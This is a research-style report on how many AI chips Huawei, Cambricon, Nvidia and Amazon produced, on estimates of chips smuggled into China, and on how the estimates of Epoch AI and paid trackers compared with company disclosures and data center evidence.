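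The table compares the estimates that give a mix of models. The last column uses the ratios implied by Epoch AI's totals, about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Dies | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1.46 million | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1.40 million | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1.05 million | 390,000 |
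| Bloomberg | up to 400,000 | 300,000 | up to 1 million | up to 370,000 |

SemiAnalysis counts 15% more chips than Bernstein, but those chips add up to about 40% more computing power. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis on the mix of chips, because SemiAnalysis explains its estimate in detail, while the other estimates are single numbers in press reports.

### Whose dies, and whose memory?

The scope of the count might explain a figure as low as 200,000, which the choice of models can't. Kessler said "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Epoch AI suggests he may have meant only chips made entirely in China.

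SemiAnalysis counts every Ascend, wherever its parts came from. It estimates that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. By its figures, all the Ascends of 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies, so Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million even if a fifth of the packages failed. The TSMC dies could therefore have covered both years' production without any from SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. In that case, 805,000 could be right for all Ascends and 200,000 for those with Chinese dies.

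Memory fits this explanation less well. A chip made entirely in China would also need Chinese HBM, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had shipped very little of it by 2025. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs. There were probably far fewer than 200,000 fully Chinese Ascends in 2025, so Kessler's figure is more likely a count of chips with Chinese dies and memory from anywhere.

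SemiAnalysis calls the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" because it thinks SMIC could easily make more. A rough calculation supports this. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies. At Mizuho's estimated yield of 30%, 24 of those dies work, enough for 12 chips, so 200,000 chips need about 17,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated that by the end of 2025 SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, so SMIC's machines were probably not the limit. However, SMIC also makes phone chips, which are smaller and easier to produce, and it may have given Ascends only a small share of its capacity.

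Kessler was also making a forecast in June, and Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei's output improved over the summer.

Revenue gives another rough check on the counts. Huawei had $7.5 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. That is about $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000 chips, but $37,500 if it sold 200,000, which is more than Nvidia charged for the much faster H100. So 200,000 is implausible as a count of everything Huawei sold. Revenue can't be used to distinguish a total of 700,000 from 800,000, because outsiders don't know the average price or exactly how many chips Huawei kept for itself.

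### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 vary even more. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies, a total of 700,000 chips or 1.6 million dies. By December, US officials deciding whether to allow H200 sales to China had reportedly considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs. The House Select Committee on China (2025) objected that China might not be able to make the 910C at scale, or at all, without TSMC. Its letter refers to nearly three million "chips" that TSMC had produced for Huawei. If these are the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis counted, they are enough for only about 1.5 million 910Cs.

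In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It bases this estimate on the memory it expects Huawei to obtain for each model.

| Model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
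| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000 chips, is a company target rather than an independent estimate. It comes from press reports of Huawei's plans, such as RTHK (2026), which cited two insiders. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but both numbers may come from the same plans.

SemiAnalysis had predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Its estimate for Chinese HBM alone was close to Epoch AI's 240,000, which is unsurprising because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's HBM wafers. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which does not need HBM, so estimates based on HBM supply miss it.

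The 910C line shows how uncertain the rest of the table is. Epoch AI starts with a stockpile of 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of it, or 166 million. It then subtracts 122 million for the chips Huawei had already made, including failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, but that number would be 150,000 if Huawei's share was 70% and 410,000 if it was 90%.

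The other 150,000 910Cs depend on HBM smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates this from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

Reported revenue supports the 2026 total less well than the 2025 total. Huawei reportedly expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. If the 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion. That leaves about $4,700 for each of the other chips, roughly half the average price in 2025. Either the 950DT sells for less than $20,000, Huawei's revenue forecast was too low, or Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips.

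Chip counts also exaggerate Huawei's growth. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Huawei chips rises by 88% from 2025 to 2026, but their total computing power rises by only 66%, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100e, because a 950 is slower than a 910C. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that the newer chip may be slower because of the limits of Chinese manufacturing.

### Cambricon publishes its numbers

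Cambricon, a smaller chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported that it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436 in 2025. These totals include cheap "edge" chips, which go into devices rather than data centers. Epoch AI removes the edge chips from the totals.

The annual report also gives growth rates, which imply that Cambricon produced 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943. Analysts had estimated that it shipped 25,000–26,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, that year. Epoch AI therefore treats the 25,042 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 units sold as edge chips. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price is about 7,200 chips, so

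AI chips sold in 2025 = 117,436 − 7,204 ≈ 110,000.

The weak step is treating a 2024 production figure as a sales figure, but an error there would change the estimate little. Cambricon sold about 103,000 AI chips in 2025 if edge chips cost half as much, and 117,000 if it sold no edge chips. The implied price of an AI chip, about 59,000 yuan, is also just below the 60,000–80,000 yuan reported in the press.

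Computing power is harder to estimate than the number of chips. Epoch AI uses a reported 8-bit speed that makes each Siyuan 590 equal to 0.26 H100e, for a total of about 29,000 H100e. A slide attributed to a Cambricon founder lists a 16-bit speed that would make each chip equal to 0.35 H100e and the total about 38,000. In either case, Cambricon contributes less than a tenth as much as Huawei, so its good disclosure does little to reduce the uncertainty in the national total.

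### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered only 2024 and gave a median of 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000 chips, with an interval of 66,000 to 440,000.

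Epoch AI makes two estimates, one from each end of the trade. The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then allows for false allegations, for chips that never arrived, and for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form,

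smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If 150,000 H100e of the alleged compute reached China and a quarter of smuggling comes to light, the total is 600,000. If a tenth comes to light, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80% does, it is less than 190,000. Epoch AI's actual estimate is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could account for nearly all of that range. There is little direct evidence for the rate, and Epoch AI's median of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

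For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, it assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips. Over the two years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the diversion and resale methods estimate the same total. Adding their results would count each chip twice. Comparing them is useful because they depend on different guesses. A badly wrong detection rate, for example, would distort the diversion estimate but not the resale estimate. The medians differ by about a third, which is reassuring, but the intervals are so wide that they would overlap even if one median were several times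 the other.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The combined interval is narrower, and its lower bound, 290,000, is higher than that of either estimate alone. This is reasonable unless the two estimates share a mistake, such as overestimating how many of the smuggled chips are recent models.

Epoch AI's agreement with CNAS is also weak evidence, because Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about sellers from the CNAS model. CNAS separately found 132 online listings in China for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable.

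Uncertainty about smuggling affects estimates of China's total compute more than the dispute about Huawei's production does. If Huawei had made only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for the country would fall by about 380,000 H100e. The interval for smuggled compute is 1.3 million H100e wide.

### What one Huawei site shows

Images of data centers could in principle show how many chips are running in China, whoever made them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* listed Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, with the latest image from August 20.

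Epoch AI counts three buildings there as operating, partly because satellite images show colored streaks on their cooling fans. Satellite cameras usually record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan can leave streaks that a stationary one does not. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building. By May, the fans showed streaks, cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI counted the building as running. It also counted Building 5 as running by August, which doubled the site's estimated computing power.

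Images can't show how full the buildings are. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are occupied, a figure reported for the wider Horinger development zone. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

Horinger's 81,000 H100e is about 11% of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025, and some of the chips may have been made in 2026. At the end of 2025, only one building was running, with about 19,000 H100e. Even 200,000 910Cs would have filled that building eight times, so Horinger can't show which estimate of Huawei's output is right. The site is more useful for estimating how many chips Huawei keeps. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had reserved about 100,000 910Cs in 2025 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. That is about 77,000 H100e, close to what Horinger now holds.

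A large site could be a better test for a single chip model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at another data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If DeepSeek installs them all by early 2027, Huawei will have made at least that many, but the site would not show how many more Huawei had sold elsewhere. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips.

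### Do the paid trackers do better?

Two paid trackers, IDC and SemiAnalysis, agree closely on Huawei. IDC estimated that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's figure for Huawei's production, though the two trackers may have relied on similar sources.

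The trackers differ widely on total shipments by Chinese designers. IDC put the 2025 total at 1.65 million. DIGITIMES forecast 2.12 million for 2026, up 136%, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. If Huawei accounted for 812,000 of those, all the other designers together would have shipped fewer than 90,000, yet IDC gives 265,000 for Alibaba's chip unit alone. DIGITIMES counts only "high-end" chips for data centers, so it may leave out many that IDC includes.

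IDC's estimate that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025 is even harder to reconcile with other evidence. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, its chip for China, in the spring before the export restrictions. At Epoch AI's average price of about $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled that year brings the total to about 700,000, less than a third of IDC's number. IDC probably includes many cheaper cards. If so, Nvidia's 55% share of IDC's count is a poor guide to its share of China's computing power.

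Cambricon's disclosed figure doesn't help much in choosing between trackers. IDC's estimate of 116,000 is within about 1% of the company's total sales, but that total includes edge chips, and IDC may have taken its number from the annual report.

In its China data, SemiAnalysis has the advantage of tracking dies, memory stacks and SMIC's capacity as well as finished chips. If subscribers can see how many of the 805,000 Ascend chips contain SMIC dies, they can check whether Kessler's 200,000 is a different estimate of the same quantity or a count of something else.

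## How far off were the estimates when companies disclosed real figures?

Estimates of AI chip counts can be checked against a few company figures. Nvidia has announced totals for two generations of GPUs, and Amazon has announced one for its Trainium2 chip. TSMC does not publish a count that could be used to check estimates of its 3 nm wafers.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide listing the company's shipments outside China as 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

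Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate is closer than it looks. According to small print on the slide, Nvidia was counting each of a Blackwell's two dies as a GPU. By the usual count of one GPU per Blackwell, it had shipped 3 million, so the estimate was 15% too low. Epoch AI's Hopper estimate was about 8% too high.

Press reports made this easy to miss. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) and CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) both gave 6 million Blackwell units without mentioning dies, and CRN also misprinted the Hopper figure as four billion. TrendForce said the Blackwells had shipped over four quarters, while CRN said "so far this year". If the figure covers only calendar 2025, the comparison should leave out the about 200,000 Blackwells that Epoch AI counts in late 2024, and the estimate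 was 22% too low. Four quarters is more likely, because Nvidia's first large Blackwell sales came in the quarter that began in late October 2024.

A true Hopper total anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 million would round to 4 million, so the estimate may have been almost exactly right. Six million dies, rounded to the nearest million, means 2.75 to 3.25 million Blackwells, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million was too low even allowing for rounding. Epoch AI points out that the chief executive of a listed company would probably round down, which would make the shortfall larger.

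Epoch AI suggests several causes for the gap and does not try to choose between them. Its own prices can be used to estimate how much of the gap each one could explain. The Blackwell chips in the model represent about $100 billion of revenue, at an average of roughly $39,000 each.

- Epoch AI may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The 300,000 extra Hoppers are worth about $8 billion, which would buy around 215,000 Blackwells, or a little under half of the 460,000 that are missing.
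- The mix of Blackwells may be wrong, since the newer B300 costs more than the B200. But even if Nvidia had sold no B300s at all, $100 billion would buy only 2.7 million Blackwells. In fact, the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue by the last quarter.
- The prices may be too high. To explain the whole gap, the average would have to be about $33,000, slightly below the low end of the ranges Epoch AI uses.

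The first two causes together give about 2.9 million, even with the impossible assumption about B300s, so the assumed prices were probably too high as well. Standalone B200s and the weaker B100 are cheaper than the versions in racks, so their sales could have lowered the average price, but racks seem to account for most Blackwells.

The two errors partly cancel out. Epoch AI's total for both generations is 6.84 million GPUs, 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. But a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, so the shortfall in computing power is larger, at about 7%.

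Nvidia announced its totals before Epoch AI published its model in January 2026, so neither comparison was a blind test. Epoch AI also raised the Hopper prices in its model that month, partly to match Nvidia's total. The Blackwell comparison is more informative, because the model missed Nvidia's total even though Epoch AI already knew it.

### Two Amazon sites and the rest of the fleet

Amazon's disclosure is a better test because it came after Epoch AI had published an estimate, and that estimate was much less accurate. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon reported in its results that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and Epoch AI replaced it with that figure in March.

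With no chip revenue to divide by a price, Epoch AI had started from Amazon's two large sites for Anthropic, New Carlisle in Indiana and Madison in Mississippi. Both are part of a program called Project Rainier. By its current estimates, New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025 and Madison about 320,000, for a total of 1.03 million. To get from there to all Trainium2s, an estimator has to guess what share of them were at those sites:

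total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s).

After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI published a model of this kind to show what the site evidence alone implies. Epoch assumed that the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. The table shows how much the total depends on these two guesses.

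| Assumption | Share of all Trainium2s at the two sites | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest shares (70% × 60%) | 42% | 2.5 million |
| Midpoints (77.5% × 75%) | 58% | 1.8 million |
| Share implied by Amazon's total | 74% | 1.4 million |
| Highest shares (85% × 90%) | 77% | 1.4 million |

The January estimate therefore corresponds to the lowest shares that Epoch AI now considers plausible. The later model's median is 1.9 million, and its 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million includes both Amazon's figure and the mistaken one.

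Some evidence available at the time pointed to a higher share. Amazon had said that its revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, when Project Rainier was coming online, which means that 60% of that quarter's revenue was new. If most of the new revenue came from Rainier, its share of the rented chips was already well above 42%. Rental revenue excludes the chips Amazon uses itself, but SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic needed far more Trainium2s than Amazon did. In December, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that more than a million Trainium2s were in production, according to Particle.news. That was only a lower limit, but he would probably have given a higher figure if the total had been 2.5 million.

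Besides any error in the shares, Epoch AI may have put too many chips at the two sites. If the sites had 1.03 million chips and that was 70% of Anthropic's, Anthropic would have had 1.48 million, more than Amazon had in total. Even at 85%, Anthropic would have had 87% of all Trainium2s. That is possible, and Amazon has said that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million of them. Amazon last gave a number for a specific site in October 2025, when CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025) quoted Jassy as saying that Rainier had 500,000 Trainium2s and would have a million by the end of the year. It is unclear whether Rainier reached a million on time.

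Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is also ambiguous. It could mean delivered chips or running ones, and it seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI thinks this might add an error of about 10%. A TechCrunch report summarized in daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab* gave 1.4 million as the total for three generations of Trainium. If that were right, there would be fewer Trainium2s and the January estimate would have been even further off. Amazon's own results give the figure for Trainium2 alone, so they are the better source.

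The mistake had little effect on the world total. The extra 1.1 million chips were equal to about 730,000 H100e, or at most 5% of the 15 million or more that Epoch AI was then reporting. But the mistake was serious for anyone comparing Amazon's in-house chips with Google's. Epoch AI was right about which of its estimates were weak. It says in its documentation that it is least confident about Trainium, and it describes the large Trainium sites as a reliable lower limit, which they were.

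### Banks and paid trackers on the same chips

The best public forecast of Trainium2 production came from Morgan Stanley, which predicted in February 2025 that TSMC would make about 1.1 million of the chips that year. SemiAnalysis's production chart, as Epoch AI reads it, shows about a quarter as many in 2024. Adding the two years gives 1.38 million, within 2% of the number Amazon disclosed a year later. The close match was probably partly luck, since the forecast was for packaging at TSMC, which happens before Amazon receives the chips.

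Morgan Stanley also expected TSMC to make 180,000 of the next chip, Trainium3, in 2025. Amazon later said that Trainium3 only started shipping at the beginning of 2026. TSMC could still have made that many in 2025, so the forecast may have been right, but counting those chips as 2025 deliveries would have been a mistake.

Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Inferentia is an older Amazon line for running models. If about 300,000 of those chips were Trainium2s, the other million were older chips. SemiAnalysis's chart implies about 200,000 older chips. Amazon has not published a figure that shows which estimate is closer. The older chips are about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so even a million would supply only a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips.

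The accuracy of SemiAnalysis's most specific early figure for Amazon is hard to judge. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, reported that Amazon was deploying a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2s for Anthropic. Ten months later the project had 500,000 and was still growing. The plan may well have been for 400,000 in December 2024, in which case the report was right and Amazon later expanded the project. A later SemiAnalysis article gave a figure of just under a million for the largest campus, but that was the number the campus would eventually hold.

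SemiAnalysis listed an average price of $24,000 for both the H100 and the H200 in 2024, close to the $25,000 implied by Huang's totals for Hopper revenue and chips. But those totals are rounded and cover about three years of sales, so an estimate of $22,000 or $29,000 would also have been compatible with them.

Omdia's counts of the Nvidia GPUs bought by Microsoft, Meta and others remain untested because Nvidia does not publish sales by customer. No estimate of Google's TPUs has been tested either, because Google has never disclosed how many it has. TPUs are the largest source of AI compute after Nvidia's GPUs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether Epoch AI's intervals for them are wide enough.

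The table collects the cases in which a company's figure allows at least a rough test.

| Estimate | Estimated | Disclosed or implied | Ratio | Did the interval hold the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs, Epoch AI | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 | Probably, but partly fitted to the disclosure |
| Blackwell GPUs, Epoch AI | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 | No |
| Trainium2, Epoch AI, January 2026 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 | Not at the usual width |
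| Trainium2, Epoch AI's later site model | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 | Yes, but published after the disclosure |
| Trainium2, Morgan Stanley plus SemiAnalysis's ratio for 2024 | 1.38 million | 1.4 million | 0.98 | No interval |
| Average Hopper price, SemiAnalysis | $24,000 | $25,000 | 0.96 | No interval |
| Cambricon's main AI chip in 2024, several analysts | 25,000–26,000 | 25,042 | 1.00–1.04 | No interval |

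Dividing Epoch AI's Hopper revenue estimate by the highest prices in its ranges gives about 3.9 million GPUs, so an interval based on those prices should just include 4 million. For Blackwell, even the upper ends of the intervals add up to slightly less than 3 million. Epoch AI described its first Trainium2 figure as a point estimate, but an interval of its usual width around 2.5 million would have started at about 1.7 million.

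The Cambricon match is the closest but the least impressive, because analysts may have taken their numbers from the company's filings. OpenAI's power figures are not a good test of Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, because Epoch AI's model uses those figures as its main input.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Nvidia has since given figures in gigawatts, racks and dollars, which are harder to compare with a chip count. With its February 2026 results, it said customers had deployed 9 GW of Blackwell systems, according to VectorShift. If this means IT power, it equals 4.1 to 4.4 million Blackwells, at 2.04 to 2.21 kW per GPU. If it means facility power, it equals about 2.9 to 3.7 million. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, 3.4 million, is near the middle of the second range but about a fifth below the first. Nvidia's figure is also for a month or two later, and sales were running at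 around a million GPUs a quarter. So Epoch AI's estimate could be about right, or it could still have the shortfall that the October disclosure revealed.

The newest figures are for Nvidia's Rubin generation. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported Rubin's first large quarter of sales. An Nvidia vice president said at a conference on December 1 that production had passed 1,000 Rubin racks a month and was still rising, according to Zheng (2026), in *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is at least 72,000 GPUs a month.

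These two numbers are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia sold 3,000 racks in the quarter, $20 billion works out to $6.7 million per rack, about twice what SemiAnalysis estimated for a rack of the first Blackwells. Rubin racks may cost much more, or the revenue may include networking equipment. The real number of racks may also be far above 1,000, in which case anyone who used "more than 1,000" as the actual production rate would undercount badly.

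Amazon's newer disclosure also gives only a lower limit. Amazon (2026) reported with its first-quarter results that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months and that over half were Trainium, which means more than 1.05 million Trainium chips. Epoch AI's delivery estimates, combined with its projection for early 2026, give about 1.3 million for the same months, which is consistent with that minimum.

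The rest of the 2.1 million is harder to explain. If 1.3 million were Trainiums, Amazon received about 800,000 other chips, presumably mostly Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI assumes Amazon bought about 9% of Nvidia's data center products, which implies only around 400,000 GPUs in 2025. The 12 months include early 2026, when purchases were probably higher, and Amazon may be including cheaper GPUs that Epoch AI doesn't count. Amazon may also be counting each Blackwell as two GPUs, as Nvidia did, which would close most of the gap. If none of this explains the gap, either Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales or its number of Trainiums is higher than Epoch AI thinks.

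A clearer test of the estimates should come soon. On the slide from October 2025, Nvidia forecast shipments of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, or 10 million if each pair of dies counts as one. Huang described the $500 billion of revenue attached to this forecast as revenue for the next five quarters, but Nvidia later clarified that it covered all of 2025 and 2026 and included networking, according to Wccftech. An actual total for those two years, in the same units, would test the estimates for both years.

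### Which site reached a gigawatt first?

Companies disclose less about individual data centers, so often the only check is whether the trackers agree. At the start of 2026, they disagreed about which AI sites were largest. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compared a SemiAnalysis ranking with Epoch AI's data. SemiAnalysis put two groups of Google sites first, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus fourth. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site with 1 GW of IT power.

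The estimates disagree partly because they define a site differently. SemiAnalysis ranked groups of campuses that fast networks join into a single system for training models, while Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb splits such groups into separate data centers. SemiAnalysis's totals also include ordinary cloud computing. It estimated that Google's Columbus sites had more than 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW was for AI.

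In Epoch AI's data for early 2026, Google's sites in Columbus, New Albany and nearby Lancaster together had about 440,000 H100e, almost as much as New Carlisle's 470,000. The definition therefore accounts for most of the difference for Columbus, but not for Omaha, where the Google sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs add up to only about 240,000. Older buildings, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out, and cloud capacity might explain the rest, or one of the firms could be wrong about how many AI chips Google has there.

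SemiAnalysis had earlier named a different site, xAI's Colossus 2, as the first gigawatt data center. In 2025, it forecast that xAI's capacity for a single training cluster would pass Meta's and Anthropic's by the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cooling for only about 200 MW that September. But the forecast was about buildings ready for chips, not chips already running, and SemiAnalysis may have been counting both of xAI's Memphis sites as one cluster. Readers can't tell whether the forecast was right without knowing how SemiAnalysis defined a single cluster.

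The owner's announcements were less accurate. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced in a post that 3DTested reproduced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the site had only 239 MW of IT power at the time. SpaceX's later stock-market filing lists 110,000 GPUs in the first group, another 110,000 in the second, and at least 220,000 in the third. According to Epoch AI's timeline, only the first group was running in January.

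Epoch AI's later estimates put Colossus 2 and New Carlisle close to a tie in the race for a gigawatt. It estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power on June 15, 2026, and projected that New Carlisle would reach its present size, which it puts at 1,037 MW, six days later. The 10% difference is much smaller than the usual error in a single site's power. The dates are uncertain too, because Epoch AI uses the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached each milestone. The order is clearer in computing power. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e and New Carlisle about 820,000, because Nvidia's newer GPUs do more computation per watt than Trainium2s.

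Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2 has held up so far. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the site would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026, and a year later it listed the site at 1.5 million. But both figures are Epoch AI's own, and SpaceX's filing supports only the first 1.1 million.

### The missing record

There appears to be no systematic public record of how accurate the paid trackers have been. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model*, an older description of the company's chip data, does not compare past estimates with later disclosures. The few figures that can be tested became public because the firm released them, a client leaked them or a journalist quoted them. They are not a fair sample, since a firm has more reason to publicize a forecast that came true.

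SemiAnalysis's client list is some evidence of quality. SemiAnalysis says all the hyperscalers and AI labs trust its data center product. Those companies know how many chips and megawatts they have, so they could check their own entries and might stop paying if the numbers were badly wrong. However, they could find the data useful despite large errors, and they have no reason to publish the results of their checks.

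It is therefore unfair to hold Epoch AI's Trainium2 mistake against it when comparing it with the paid trackers, because the mistake is public only because Epoch AI published both the estimate and the correction. A paid tracker could have made an equally large error in a spreadsheet that only its subscribers saw, or it could have had the right number a year early. The available evidence can't show whether the paid totals are more accurate than the free ones, or how large the trackers' typical errors are. A subscriber who kept the SemiAnalysis spreadsheet from autumn 2025 could compare its Blackwell and Trainium2 rows with the 3 million and 1.4 million that the companies disclosed.

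## How much do public estimates rely on the paid data?

Some of the numbers behind Epoch AI's free estimates come from paid trackers and bank analysts, usually through a press report or a free article. The free estimates would get worse if analysts stopped giving figures away. A match between a free count and a paid one can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because both may use the same data.

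### Where the inputs come from

The table sorts the main inputs to Epoch AI's estimates by origin.

| Public estimate | From companies and public records | From paid trackers, banks and the press |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip sales | Revenue, remarks on the product mix, totals for Hopper and Blackwell | GPU and server prices (SemiAnalysis, HSBC) |
| Google's TPUs | Broadcom's AI revenue, Meta's spending with Broadcom | Google's share in 2025, component prices, some evidence on margins (UBS) |
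| Amazon's Trainium2 | The total of 1.4 million | Timing of production (SemiAnalysis) |
| Huawei's chips, 2024–25 | Nothing | Number and mix (SemiAnalysis, Bernstein) |
| Cambricon's chips | Units made and sold | Chip speed, checks on the count |
| Owners of Nvidia's chips | Largest customers' combined share, capital spending, CoreWeave's filings | Split between the largest customers (Omdia, Bloomberg), their discounts (SemiAnalysis) |
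| 3 nm wafers | TSMC's revenue by process | Price per wafer, TSMC's share of world capacity |
| Packaging capacity | TSMC's packaging revenue, as a loose limit | Capacity at each year-end (SemiWiki, TrendForce) |
| HBM supply | Micron's figures for the yearly market, remarks by SK Hynix | Suppliers' quarterly market shares (Counterpoint) |
| Data centers' power | Permits, satellite images, company statements | Little |
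| Chips by country | Customs records | Huawei's production |

The site estimates also rely indirectly on analysts' figures, because Epoch AI often infers which chips a building holds from what it thinks the owner bought.

Many of an estimate's sources can also come from one firm. Epoch AI cites Jensen Huang's totals and six other pieces of evidence for the price of an H100: a CNBC report on analysts' views, a *Financial Times* article, three SemiAnalysis estimates from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI's own small sample of public price listings. The *Financial Times* got its price from SemiAnalysis, so four of the six come from SemiAnalysis.

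### What would survive without the analysts

If analysts stopped releasing figures, the old ones would stay public, so public estimates would get worse over time. This has already begun for estimates of who buys Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI had no new analyst figures for 2025. Nvidia's statements implied that the large cloud companies' combined share had risen by at least five percentage points, but didn't show which companies' shares had risen.

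Without the paid data, the estimate of Nvidia's chip count would lose the least accuracy. Huang said in March 2024 that a standalone B200 would cost $30,000–40,000. In Epoch AI's model, Blackwell revenue up to October 2025 is roughly $100 billion. Dividing that by Huang's range gives 2.5–3.3 million GPUs, and Nvidia's own figure was 3 million. Epoch AI's estimate, which relies partly on analysts' prices for whole racks, was 2.54 million, so the analysts' prices did not help much in this case. Nvidia's chips provide about two thirds of the world's AI compute, so the estimate of the world total would stay fairly reliable too.

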